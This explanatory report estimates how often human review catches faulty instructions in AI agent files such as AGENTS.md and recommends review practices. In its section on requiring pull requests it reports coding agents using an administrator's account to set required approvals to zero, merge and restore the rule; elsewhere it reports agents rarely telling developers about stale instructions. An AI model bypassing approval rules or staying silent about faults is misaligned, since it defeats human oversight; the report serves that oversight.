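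The number of faults reviewers find depends a good deal on the study's design. Reviewers who know what the researchers are interested in will look for it, so Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, told participants that the study was about improving code review and didn't mention security until later. The faults also can't be too obvious. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, left out bugs that would crash the program, because developers would rarely submit such code for review. Researchers also have to decide whether a vague remark like "is this safe?" counts as finding the fault.

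We can't calculate a detection rate from comments on real pull requests, because nobody knows how many faults were there. If a reviewer makes three objections to a new AGENTS.md, the file may have had three faults or thirty. People left substantive comments on 16% to 17% of the pull requests in Yang and colleagues' sample, which is consistent with either excellent or very poor reviewing.

Reviewers seem to leave many issues unmentioned. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with reviews people had already written. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions people had made, but it raised many issues they hadn't mentioned, and about 40% of those were meaningful. The reviewers may have missed them or thought them too minor to mention.

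Comments are also an imperfect record of what review fixes. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues compared the code before and after each round of review. They found that 10% to 22% of the changes did not come from a written comment, and that 7% to 35% of comments led to no change.

### Experiments with planted faults

Experiments that measure people's detection rates are fairly rare. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, examined 139 papers and found that most evaluations of aids for reviewers involved no human reviewers.

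Tufano and colleagues provide the best overall average. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and recruited 29 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Most of the issues made the code harder to understand or change, but some were bugs, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. In the 24 reviews done without AI assistance, participants found a median of 50% of the planted issues. They also noticed different things. Three people who reviewed the number converter raised a total of eight issues in places where only one of them commented.

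Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order gives almost the same average. Each of the 106 participants had two bugs to find, and they found 102 of the 212 (48%).

Reviewers find some faults much more often than these averages suggest and others much less often, as two experiments on security show most clearly. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Some received a version that pasted a user's text straight into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query. This flaw, SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The others received a version that accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. Both versions also had an ordinary bug in how they handled an unusual case, which let the researchers check that participants were making an effort.

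Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, planted two other flaws in a change that 150 people reviewed. One was a log message that exposed private data, and the other was protecting passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. The researchers told some participants to look for security problems and gave others no special instructions.

| Planted fault | Told to look for security problems? | Reviewers who found it |
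|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | No | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| SQL injection | No | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Unchecked quantity | No | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | No | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Outdated password protection | Yes | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Private data in a log | No | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| Private data in a log | Yes | 19 of 41 (46%) |

The 2021 paper describes SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found than the unchecked quantity, but that is a ratio of odds. In terms of detection rates, it's about three times. (The paper's text also gives the lower rate as 18%, which doesn't match its own count of 14 out of 66.)

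The log message is very close to line 7 of the shop's edit, "If a refund fails, log the whole request." Only one reviewer noticed it without being told to think about security, and that reviewer worked at a bank that emails staff about card numbers in logs. With just 33 reviewers, the true share who would notice it unprompted could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

Most of the people who missed the problem could probably have understood it. They most often said they had missed it because they were concentrating on something other than security. Telling people to look for security problems raised the detection rate to 46%. Adding a checklist to that instruction made no clear difference.

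Telling reviewers that code contains a flaw helps them find some faults more than others. In the 2021 experiment, the researchers told everyone who had missed the flaw that the code contained one and asked them to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. Some of them may have found the flaw because they looked a second time, not because they were warned.

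In ordinary work, reviewers are usually like the participants who got no instruction. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on in review. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports a review experiment in which 124 freelance developers paid attention to security intermittently and looked for different things when they did.

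People who set out to find security problems also miss many of them. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily better at it. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

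Newer studies don't provide better estimates of the share of faults reviewers find. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python files with planted faults. Participants looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, by up to 60% for more complex code, although people had written all of it. The researchers didn't score how many faults participants found, so it isn't known whether looking longer helped them find more.

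*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with AI assistants. Only two of the developers caught security issues that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the assistant's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further concerns, and it named one the developer hadn't thought of. So only one person in 14 caught a problem by reading the code. This result is consistent with the low rates in the table, although the sessions weren't a controlled experiment with the same faults in each, and the developers were checking work they had requested themselves.

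### Older figures from formal inspections

Claims that review catches most defects often go back to research on formal inspections, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. A panel of experts read the code beforehand, then met to go through it together under fixed rules. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) cites the best-known figure, Boehm and Basili's statement that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects.

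That figure is for reviews in general, not for a single reader. If four reviewers noticed faults independently, each would need to find only about 20% of the faults for the panel to find 60%. Real reviewers tend to miss some of the same faults, so the individual rate would have to be higher, but it could still be well below 60%.

The meeting probably contributed little. Beller and colleagues cite four studies in which meetings didn't improve defect finding and one in which they did. Any advantage more likely came from the preparation and the slow reading.

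The blog Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the 2010 book *Making Software*, reports that a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, provided they read fewer than about 50 lines in those ten minutes. At that pace, a 200-line instruction file would take at least 40 minutes to review. The blog also reports that review finds 60% more defects for 15% more time. That figure isn't independent support for the older one, because Boehm was an author of the book it comes from.

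A colleague who reviews a pull request between other tasks works under very different conditions. The experiments with planted faults are much closer to modern practice, so the estimate should rely on them more.

### What reviewers' findings are about

Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects found in nine industrial code reviews and 23 student ones, and 75% didn't affect the software's visible behaviour. These defects, such as confusing names, missing comments and overly long functions, made the code harder to understand and modify.

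Beller and colleagues found the same 75:25 split in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two open-source projects. Of the more than 30 projects they considered that claimed to review code, only these two reviewed every change. An older analysis of 130 inspection sessions, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, classed 60% of findings as maintainability issues, 18% as functional issues and 22% as false alarms.

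The share of review findings that concern maintainability depends on the mix of faults in the change as well as on the reviewer, so a high share doesn't show that reviewers are worse at finding functional bugs. Suppose a change has 10 functional bugs and 90 maintainability problems, and a reviewer finds five of the bugs and 15 of the other problems. Maintainability problems then make up 75% of the findings, although the reviewer found half the bugs and only a sixth of the maintainability problems.

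Instruction files probably have a different mix of faults from code. Tests remove many functional bugs from code before review, but instruction files have no equivalent, so reviewers may have to catch more of the faults that change an agent's behaviour.

Reviewers' comments don't seem to reflect this. In the comparison with build files, at most 22% of people's comments on instruction files concerned correctness, close to the 25% for functional defects in code. Mäntylä and Lassenius also mention an industrial study of document inspections in which only 17% of the faults found would have carried over into the code. A reviewer who leaves six comments on AGENTS.md may improve the document without changing what an agent does.

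### What predicts a missed defect

Reviews of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, provide evidence about which faults reviewers miss. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. They found the first group by searching 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 words, such as "overflow" and "deadlock", and checking the results by hand. They found the second group by tracing fixed security bugs back to the changes that introduced them.

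This is a case-control study, a design that medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with people who don't. It can show how the groups differ, but not how common the disease is, because the groups' sizes depend on how the researchers collected them. Dividing 516 by the total of 890 gives 58%, but this isn't a detection rate, because the 516 caught defects exclude any whose review comments used none of the search words, and the 374 missed defects exclude any that nobody has discovered yet.

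| Security defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Exposing a resource to the wrong users | 15 | 35 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Failing to validate input | 9 | 72 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

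Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that require running the code or understanding a larger part of the system. Their method may exaggerate this difference. The search words included "race" and "deadlock", so reviews that caught problems with parallel tasks were easy to find. A dangerous function that reviewers missed would probably appear in the bug tracker under the damage it caused. But the experiments support the same conclusion, since SQL injection is visible in a line or two and the unchecked quantity takes more thought to notice.

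In the study, the number of directories a change touched was the strongest predictor of a missed defect. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, and less likely if the file had already been through many commits. The odds of catching a defect were 4.55 times as high when the change was a bug fix.

People who had done more reviews overall did slightly worse. Paul and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired or rushed, or that security takes skills that general reviewing doesn't teach. In 2021, however, Braz and colleagues found that people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the planted flaw. But even a busy reviewer has only one change to look at in an experiment, so the effects of a heavy workload may not show up there.

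If these patterns hold for instruction files, reviewers are more likely to miss a line of AGENTS.md when it arrives with code from several folders than when it arrives on its own. A colleague who regularly reviews that file would also be a better choice of reviewer than whoever has done the most reviews. However, these are correlations from one project, and they concern security defects in code.

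### What carries over to instructions

In most of these experiments, reviewers could find the faults without looking anything up. Braz and colleagues designed the 2021 change so that the visible code was enough to detect either flaw, and Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could understand. An instruction rarely comes with the evidence needed to check it, so a reviewer who reads only the diff has a disadvantage that these participants didn't have. Missing evidence can make a large difference to AI reviewers. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they found anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how clearly the code itself revealed the convention it broke.

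Real reviewers also have an advantage over the participants, who did not know the code. A colleague at the shop may remember the switch from decimal prices to whole cents and object to line 5 at once. This helps only if someone with that knowledge does the review.

The participants were also more careful than usual. They knew that researchers would read their reviews, and the security experiments excluded people who showed little sign of doing the task. Their detection rates are therefore suitable for estimating what attentive reviewers find, but would be too high for everyone who clicks "approve". The experiments also had far more faults than ordinary edits do, with an average of four per program in Tufano and colleagues' study. Someone who has just approved 20 harmless edits to AGENTS.md probably checks the next one less carefully.

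Some of the issues that Tufano and colleagues planted were comments that didn't match the code, much like false statements in an instruction file. The researchers found no reliable difference in detection between types of issue, but with 48 issues they could easily have missed a difference.

Requirements documents are the most similar to instruction files of the materials researchers have tested with planted or known defects. They describe in prose what a program should do, and a reader can't run them. *Less is More* cites two experiments on inspecting them, and in both, readers with a checklist found about as many defects as readers without one. That matches the result for code, which slightly supports using code experiments here. But the comparison doesn't provide a detection rate for prose, so the estimate still relies on experiments with code.

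### A range for attentive reviewers

An attentive reviewer here means someone who reads every changed line of the instruction file and makes some effort to check it, without being told what might be wrong. Their chance of noticing a fault depends heavily on the kind of fault.

Checkable faults are ones a reviewer can settle by looking something up or running a command. In the shop's edit, these are lines 1 to 6, which include the wrong folder, the wrong Node version and the false claim about the unit tests. Faults of judgement can't be settled this way, so the reviewer has to think through what agents would do with the line. These include lines 7 to 9 and the original replacement of `npm test` with `npm run test:unit`, since both commands work.

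| Kind of fault | Closest results for code | Estimated detection rate | Single figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 48%, 50% and 52% for ordinary faults, 65% for SQL injection | 30% to 60% | 45% |
| Judgement | 3%, 21% and 21% for less visible security flaws | 5% to 30% | 15% |

These estimates are inferences from experiments on code, and no one has tested them on instruction files. In three of those experiments, reviewers found about half the faults, which is the starting point for checkable faults here. The point estimate is a little lower than half because a reviewer has to leave the diff to check an instruction. The bottom of the range is for reviewers who check only a few statements, and the top is for those who run the commands and open the files.

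For faults of judgement, 15% is the average of the three results from reviewers who had no security instructions. The range extends to 30% because a colleague's knowledge of the project should help, and because 32% of reviewers had found the unchecked quantity by the end of their second look. A reviewer told what to worry about could do better, judging by the 46% and 61% in *Less is More*.

The estimate for judgement is the weaker of the two because many questions about instructions have no definite answer, whereas a security flaw is clearly a flaw once someone points it out. The range should fit line 7 reasonably well, since reviewers in *Less is More* faced nearly the same fault. It fits "Write clean, maintainable code" badly, because a reviewer who leaves that line alone may have noticed it and judged it harmless.

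## Calculating the chance that a faulty instruction is caught

The detection rates for attentive reviewers apply only to edits that reach such a reviewer, and somebody still has to fix what the reviewer finds. Multiplying the chances gives the share of faults that review stops:

```
chance caught before merge = r × e × d × f
```

Each term is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the fault got through the stages before it.

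| Term | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | The edit arrives in a pull request open to someone besides the author | 0.5 or 1 | Assumption |
| e | A reviewer engages with the instruction file | 0.276 | Share of pull requests with a substantive comment on it |
| d | An engaged reviewer finds this fault | 0.45 if checkable, 0.15 if a matter of judgement | Inferred from experiments on code |
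| f | Someone fixes the fault before the merge | 0.7 | Share of reviewers' concerns that authors acted on |

Nobody has measured r. Dos Santos and colleagues counted 760 commits and 383 pull requests, which is consistent with an r anywhere from about 0.5 to 1 in popular projects. If a developer pushes every edit straight to the main branch, r is 0 and review catches no faulty instructions.

The average d depends on how common each kind of fault is. In Yang and colleagues' sample, about 80% of the concerns people raised were checkable and 20% were matters of judgement. Reviewers miss more of the judgement faults, so these make up more than 20% of the faults actually present. If reviewers find 45% of checkable faults and 15% of judgement faults, the faults present would split about 57 to 43, and the average d would be 0.32, rounded to 0.3 in the cases below.

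The value of f comes from the same study, in which authors acted on about 70% of the concerns. They were no less likely to act when a concern depended on judgement. Serious faults seem to be fixed at about the same rate, since *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that developers in two open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, fixed 65.9% of the security defects reviewers pointed out.

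### Three cases

Suppose developers propose 1,000 faulty edits. In the first column below, half of the edits skip pull requests. In the second, a rule requires a pull request for every edit. The third column shows a disciplined team, assuming that reviewers engage with 90% of edits and authors fix 90% of the problems reviewers find.

| | Half skip pull requests | All in pull requests | Disciplined team |
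|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty edits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In a pull request | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A reviewer engages | 138 | 276 | 900 |
| The reviewer finds the fault | 41 | 83 | 270 |
| Someone fixes it before the merge | 29 | 58 | 243 |
| Share caught | 2.9% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

Assuming higher detection rates raises the chance of catching a fault, but only to a limited extent. In the second case, the chance would be 12% even if every fault were checkable and reviewers found 60% of them, the top of the estimated range. The disciplined team would have a 41% chance if its reviewers found half the faults.

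An e of 0.9 is hard to reach. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the average project merges 30.5% of people's pull requests with no human review of any file. Naming someone responsible for a file doesn't guarantee that they review it either. GitHub lets a project list code owners, people whose approval it can require for changes to given files. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) found that, among repositories where such a list covered at least 90% of the files, an owner had reviewed, approved or merged the sampled pull request in only 42%. Many of those projects probably requested the owner's review without requiring it.

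A small team may also lack a second person who knows the file. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical instruction file had a single author, and that the most active contributor made between 88% and 96% of the recorded edits on average, depending on the format. Some of this concentration is inevitable because the typical file had only two recorded edits, but the person who knows AGENTS.md best is still often the one proposing the change.

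### Which term matters most

Because the formula multiplies its terms, raising any of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, but some terms can rise further than others. The table starts from the first case, in which review catches 2.9% of faults, and shows the effect of raising one term at a time, first to a level a determined team might reach and then to its maximum.

| Term improved | Ambitious level | Share caught | Share caught if perfect |
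|---|---|---|---|
| r, from 0.5 | 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| e, from 0.276 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| d, from 0.3 | 0.45 | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| f, from 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Greater reviewer engagement could raise the chance of catching a faulty instruction the most. Sending every edit through a pull request ranks second and is the easiest change to make, since a repository setting can enforce it.

In the first case, even a perfect reviewer would miss about 90% of faults, because the reviewer would never look at most faulty edits. Even if r, d and f were all perfect, review could catch at most 27.6% of faults, the value of e. Training reviewers or giving them better tools for finding faults therefore achieves little in a project where they usually skip the file.

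Once e is high, improving detection matters more than raising e further. In the disciplined team, raising e from 0.9 to 1 would lift the catch rate only from 24% to 27%, while perfect detection would lift it to 81%. The gain from better detection is largest for faults of judgement, where d is lowest. It's also more attainable than it looks, given how much Braz and colleagues raised detection just by telling reviewers to look for security problems.

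### Where the estimate could be wrong

The formula works even if the stages aren't independent, as long as each value describes the faults that got through the earlier stages. The values here only roughly fit that condition, because they come from different projects and from reviewers working under different conditions, and some measure something slightly different from what the formula requires. The next table starts with the case where every edit goes through a pull request, then changes one thing at a time.

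| Change | The 5.8% was | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 4.4% of pull requests with human discussion of the file, from dos Santos and colleagues | Too high | 0.9% |
| Count only people's substantive comments (e = 0.165) | Too high | 3.5% |
| Add back the 895 candidates Yang and colleagues dropped, as if none had comments (e = 0.21) | Too high | 4.4% |
| Suppose reviewers engage more often where faults are easy to see | Too low | 7.1% |
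| Suppose every person who commented on anything had read the instruction file (e = 0.49) | Too low | 10.3% |
| Suppose half the edits had nothing wrong with them | Too low | 11.6% |
| Suppose every substantive comment identified the fault (no d) | Too low | 19.3% |

The last row reflects the most serious problem, which is that e and d overlap. The study could recognise engagement only from a substantive comment, and anyone who leaves one has already found something to object to. A reviewer who reads the whole file but misses the fault leaves no such comment, so the estimate excludes them from e and then applies d as though e had included them. Dropping d removes this double counting but overestimates the chance that the fault is caught, because a reviewer who asks for a missing example can still overlook a wrong test command.

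Reviewers may also leave no comment because an edit is fine. The formula applies to faulty edits, whereas e is an average over all edits. If half the edits were faultless and drew no objections, reviewers must have commented on 55% of the rest. Nobody knows what proportion of edits are faultless. The smells that dos Santos and colleagues found in most files don't establish this proportion, because a flawed file can receive a good edit.

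Combining that assumption with the last row of the table would raise the estimate to 39%. That figure would be right only if half the edits were faultless and every objection to the others identified the fault that mattered.

The row about visible faults assumes that reviewers engage with 40% of edits that have a checkable fault and 15% of edits that have a fault of judgement, which keeps the average engagement rate near 0.276. Reviewers then catch more faults overall, because they engage more often with edits whose faults are easier to detect. But the catch rate for faults of judgement falls from 2.9% to 1.6%, so an average over both kinds overstates how well review works on the lines that are hardest to judge.

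Attention probably also links the stages. In Braz and colleagues' experiment with the exposed log data, participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the exposure. Teams that usually engage with instruction files may also spend more time on them, which would make d higher where e is higher. Multiplying averages from different teams ignores this link, so the result is slightly too low.

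The average also doesn't show how much projects differ. Of the packages that Imtiaz and Williams studied, 29.7% had no reviewed code in any of the updates examined, while 9.0% had every update fully reviewed. If instruction edits follow the same pattern, few projects are close to the average.

Yang and colleagues warn that their 70% figure for f is "partly by construction", because they were more likely to discard a concern that the author had ignored. But they discarded so few that restoring them all would lower f by only about one percentage point. A bigger worry is that f counts every concern that was acted on, even if the fix was wrong, which makes it somewhat too high.

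Three other errors are harder to quantify. Ordinary reviewers are probably less careful than the participants whose results gave the d values, and tampering is probably harder to catch than an honest mistake. Both make the estimate too high. In the other direction, authors may check their own edits more carefully when they expect a colleague to look, which prevents faults that are never counted as catches.

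### Noticing after the merge

People also discover bad instructions later, when an agent does something odd. This limits the damage but comes too late to count in the formula.

Agents often don't tell developers that an instruction is faulty. In experiments by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents acted on a stale path in 133 runs, but their final reply mentioned the problem in only 21 of them (16%), and none suggested correcting the file. Whether the problem was mentioned seemed to depend on when the agent found it. When the bug report named the broken function, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its own fix, and it mentioned this in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vague, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

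Suppose, as a guess, that a developer corrects the file after half of such mentions. Each encounter then has about an 8% chance of leading to a correction, so agents would encounter the faulty line about 13 times on average before anyone fixed it.

The chance that an agent points out a faulty instruction depends on the product. When an instruction file contradicted the code's conventions, Xu and Wu found that Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and Codex in 2 of 80. Even a clear report can mislead developers. One of Claude Code's replies described the existing modules as the ones that "go against CLAUDE.md", so a developer in a hurry might change the code to match the outdated instruction.

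Xu and Wu also traced how long real stale lines lasted. For 13 days, a skill file at Supabase, a database platform, listed the dashboard's interface library as React 18, a version the team had already replaced. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Someone corrected these lines, so they can't show how long the others last.

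All these faults contradicted something an agent could see, but the online shop's `npm run test:unit` line doesn't, so the agent has nothing to report. The faults that reviewers are most likely to miss are therefore often also the least likely to be found in later sessions.

### How many faults get through

Here are the three cases again, now showing how many of every 100 faulty edits reach the shared code.

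| Case | Checkable faults | Faults of judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half skip pull requests | 96 | 99 | 97 |
| All in pull requests | 91 | 97 | 94 |
| Disciplined team | 64 | 88 | 76 |

If a project's next 100 edits all go through pull requests and 20 of them are faulty, review at the estimated rate will catch about one of the 20, while the disciplined team will catch about five. At the estimated rate, knowing that an edit went through a pull request barely changes the odds that it is sound.

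The catch rate needed to count as oversight depends on how much harm a missed fault does. For low-stakes rules, such as a folder's location or a formatting preference, half seems a reasonable minimum because agents recover from many of these faults and the team can easily correct the file later. The disciplined team catches only 36% of checkable faults. To reach half, it would need a d of about 0.62, slightly above the top of the estimated range.

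For high-stakes rules, such as those on handling customer data, granting permissions or deploying software, a 95% chance of catching a fault is a more suitable minimum, because one missed fault can do irreversible harm. A team that sees one such faulty edit a year would then miss one about every 20 years. If it caught only 12%, as the disciplined team does with faults of judgement, it would miss one in about seven years out of eight.

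For a 95% chance of catching a faulty instruction, each of the four stages would have to succeed almost 99% of the time. No experiment on code found individual reviewers close to that rate, even when the researchers told them what kind of problem to look for. For high-stakes rules, approval from one colleague, even a conscientious one, isn't enough. The team also needs a safeguard that still works when the reviewer misses the fault, such as denying the agent access to the customer data.

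## Changing who reviews and how

Teams can decide who reviews an edit to an instruction file, what is submitted with it and which questions the reviewer has to answer, though none of this guarantees that the reviewer will notice a bad instruction. The steps below are in the order a team would set them up.

| Step | What it should improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require a pull request | Whether anyone besides the author sees the edit | Good, because the platform enforces it |
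| 2. Name code owners and require their approval | Whether a knowledgeable reviewer looks at it | One before-and-after study of code |
| 3. Give instruction edits their own pull request | Whether the reviewer reads the instruction file | Mixed |
| 4. Keep edits small | Whether the reviewer finds the fault | Indirect |
| 5. Ask for the reason and the agent failure behind it | Detection of faults of judgement | No direct test |
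| 6. Give the reviewer a short checklist | Detection of every kind of fault | Mixed |
| 7. Count only people's approvals | Whether a person made the decision | One company's experience |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these steps on instruction files.

### Requiring a pull request

A team can require a second account to approve each change before it merges, but GitHub applies this rule to a whole branch, so the team can't easily impose it on AGENTS.md alone. The rule also has to cover administrators. At the startup Manji describes, 264 of 391 changes merged without this approval while administrators were exempt. Once the rule covered everyone and stayed on, every change merged into the main branch had prior approval from a second account.

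Developers usually bypass the rule in emergencies. During a week of urgent security work between those two periods, the company merged 18 of 59 pull requests without prior approval. Fourteen of these were approved later, and four never were. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Coding agents made these settings changes using an administrator's account.

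An edit to an instruction file is rarely urgent, since a team can stop running agents while it fixes a harmful line. The bigger risk is an urgent code fix that also changes AGENTS.md, because the emergency exception to normal review then covers both changes. Barring instruction edits from emergency pull requests would prevent this.

### Naming owners for the files

On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which files. Here is one for the online shop:

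```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
*             @shop/developers
AGENTS.md     @mei @jonas
CLAUDE.md     @mei @jonas
/.claude/     @mei @jonas
/.github/     @mei @jonas
```

The second and third patterns match those files in any folder. The `.claude` folder can hold skill files and agent permissions, and the `.github` folder holds Copilot's instructions and the CODEOWNERS file. Any document that CLAUDE.md imports needs an owner too.

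GitHub's *About code owners* describes several rules that can undo this protection unnoticed. When several patterns match a file, the last one wins. If someone later adds `*.md @shop/writers` at the bottom, the writers become the owners of AGENTS.md, and Mei and Jonas stop getting review requests for it. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and doesn't assign an owner who lacks write access. By default, it only requests the owners' review, and an administrator has to turn on a setting to require their approval. Even then, approval from one owner is enough when the line names two.

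The best evidence on what owners do comes from *Automated Code Review Assignments*, which compared the year before and the year after popular projects adopted a CODEOWNERS file. In the 139 projects that named individual owners, those owners did 26% more reviewing per pull request, but the total number of review actions per pull request rose only 2%. The owners' share of review actions rose from 20% to 25%, while the share done by people who had written much of the code fell from 45% to 32%. Naming owners seems to have redistributed review work without adding much to it.

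That could still help with instruction files, because reviewing them well depends heavily on knowing the project. It could also hurt if the named owner knows the project less well than the previous reviewer. In the same study, 79% of individual owners weren't among their project's 100 most frequent committers. Some were active reviewers, but a few had recorded no commits or reviews in three years.

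The study didn't measure defects, and no other research seems to show whether code-owner rules reduce them. Its data also didn't show which projects required an owner's approval. Most apparently didn't require it, since only 15 of the 120 projects with enough data had an owner's approval on at least 90% of the relevant pull requests. The median project had it on 41%. A team that enforces the rule should therefore see more participation than these projects did.

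Ownership is most likely to fail because owners are overloaded. About 64% of the CODEOWNERS files in the study had a pattern covering the whole repository. Someone who owns everything is asked to review every pull request, so a request about AGENTS.md looks like any other. The median project also named just one individual. If that person is on holiday, edits wait or someone overrides the rule, and if that person is the author, nobody else can give the required approval. The shop's two owners have only a handful of files, so a request to them stands out.

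For high-stakes rules, a team may want more than one approval. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that requires a chosen number of approvals from named teams for files matching a pattern. Two reviewers who each find 15% of the faults of judgement would together find about 28% if they noticed faults independently, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. Even 28% is far too low to rely on when customer data is at stake.

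The setting can only cover whole files, so the shop would have to move its payment rules into a separate file. But if it put them in `services/payments/AGENTS.md`, a Codex session started in the top folder would never load them.

### Separate and small edits

Putting instruction edits in their own pull request should keep reviewers from skipping them and reading only the code. Evidence from other supporting files is mixed. Reviewers commented on tests much more often when the tests were submitted alone, but submitting build files alone made no such difference.

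*The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* reports a controlled experiment in which some reviewers got a change that mixed several purposes and others got the same work split into smaller, self-contained changes. The two groups found about as many defects and understood the reasons for the change about equally well. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that splitting might matter more for larger changes or for people who review many changes a day.

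This null result is weaker evidence against separate pull requests than it might seem, because the participants were reviewing code in a study and had every reason to read all of it. Splitting a change may help much more when reviewers would otherwise skip the instruction file.

The one exception should be corrections that a code change makes necessary, such as updating the location of the payment tests. These edits still need the owners' approval, and the author can mention them in the pull request's title so that nobody overlooks them.

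Small edits are easier to check. Davila and Nunes cite an experiment in which reviewers performed worse on larger, more complex changes. It also found that people with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places. A line that contradicts another instruction file is that kind of defect. A reviewer can check each of three new lines for conflicts, but probably won't do the same for 800 new words. For a new file, a team can start with the few commands every agent needs and add other rules once there is evidence they are needed.

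Small additions can still bloat a file, so someone has to read the whole file from time to time. Once a quarter is probably enough for most projects. The reader can also find lines that have become outdated even though no one edited them.

### Asking for the reason

Most instructions don't include a reason. Suppose a developer adds "Ask before changing `services/payments/`" and links to two pull requests in which agents broke refunds. The reviewer can then see why the rule exists and might suggest a narrower one, such as asking only before changes to the refund calculation.

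A link to the agent session where the failure happened is better than an explanation alone, because it is easy to write a plausible explanation for a bad rule. The link lets the reviewer check that the problem happened and that the new line addresses it.

No experiment has tested whether reasons help reviewers find faulty instructions, and giving reasons could even make reviewers more trusting. The requirement is also awkward for rules that prevent something that hasn't happened yet, such as a ban on editing the production database. In those cases the author should say that no agent has done it and explain what would happen if one did.

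### What experiments on checklists found

Braz and colleagues also tested checklists in their security experiment, in which people reviewed code that logged private data and used an outdated method to protect passwords. Two of the four groups got a checklist as well as the instruction to look for security problems. The longer checklist had 22 questions, cut down from a widely used list of 78. The shorter one had seven, all relevant to the code, which made it close to an ideal checklist. Participants had to go through every item, and the software warned them if they left any unanswered.

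| What reviewers received | Found the private data in the log | Found the outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Told to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, plus 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, plus 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

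Neither checklist clearly improved on the instruction alone, but the groups were too small to rule out a gain of up to about 20 percentage points. No group received a checklist without the instruction. In everyday work nobody tells reviewers what to worry about, so a checklist may be their only guidance and could have some of the effect that the instruction had here.

The participants' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 found it helpful, often because it prompted them to reread code they had skimmed. But a question about weak password protection doesn't help someone who thinks the method is fine, and one participant had judged the method "a good choice". A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

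Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) tested how much guidance reviewers need. They had 70 developers work without help, with an ordinary checklist, or with a guided checklist, a tool that led them through the review step by step. The guided checklist worked better for a simple review and the ordinary one for a complex review. Overall, they found no strong relationship between guidance and performance. Wurzel Gonçalves told the magazine Horizons that the guided version "limits the individual approach" in complex tasks, and that the participants had little reviewing experience.

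Other results on checklists are just as mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a study in which a checklist helped undergraduates find more problems and halved their false alarms. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists tend to help with complex reviews and may hinder simple ones. An edit to AGENTS.md is simple to read but hard to check, so it isn't obvious whether a checklist would help or hinder its review.

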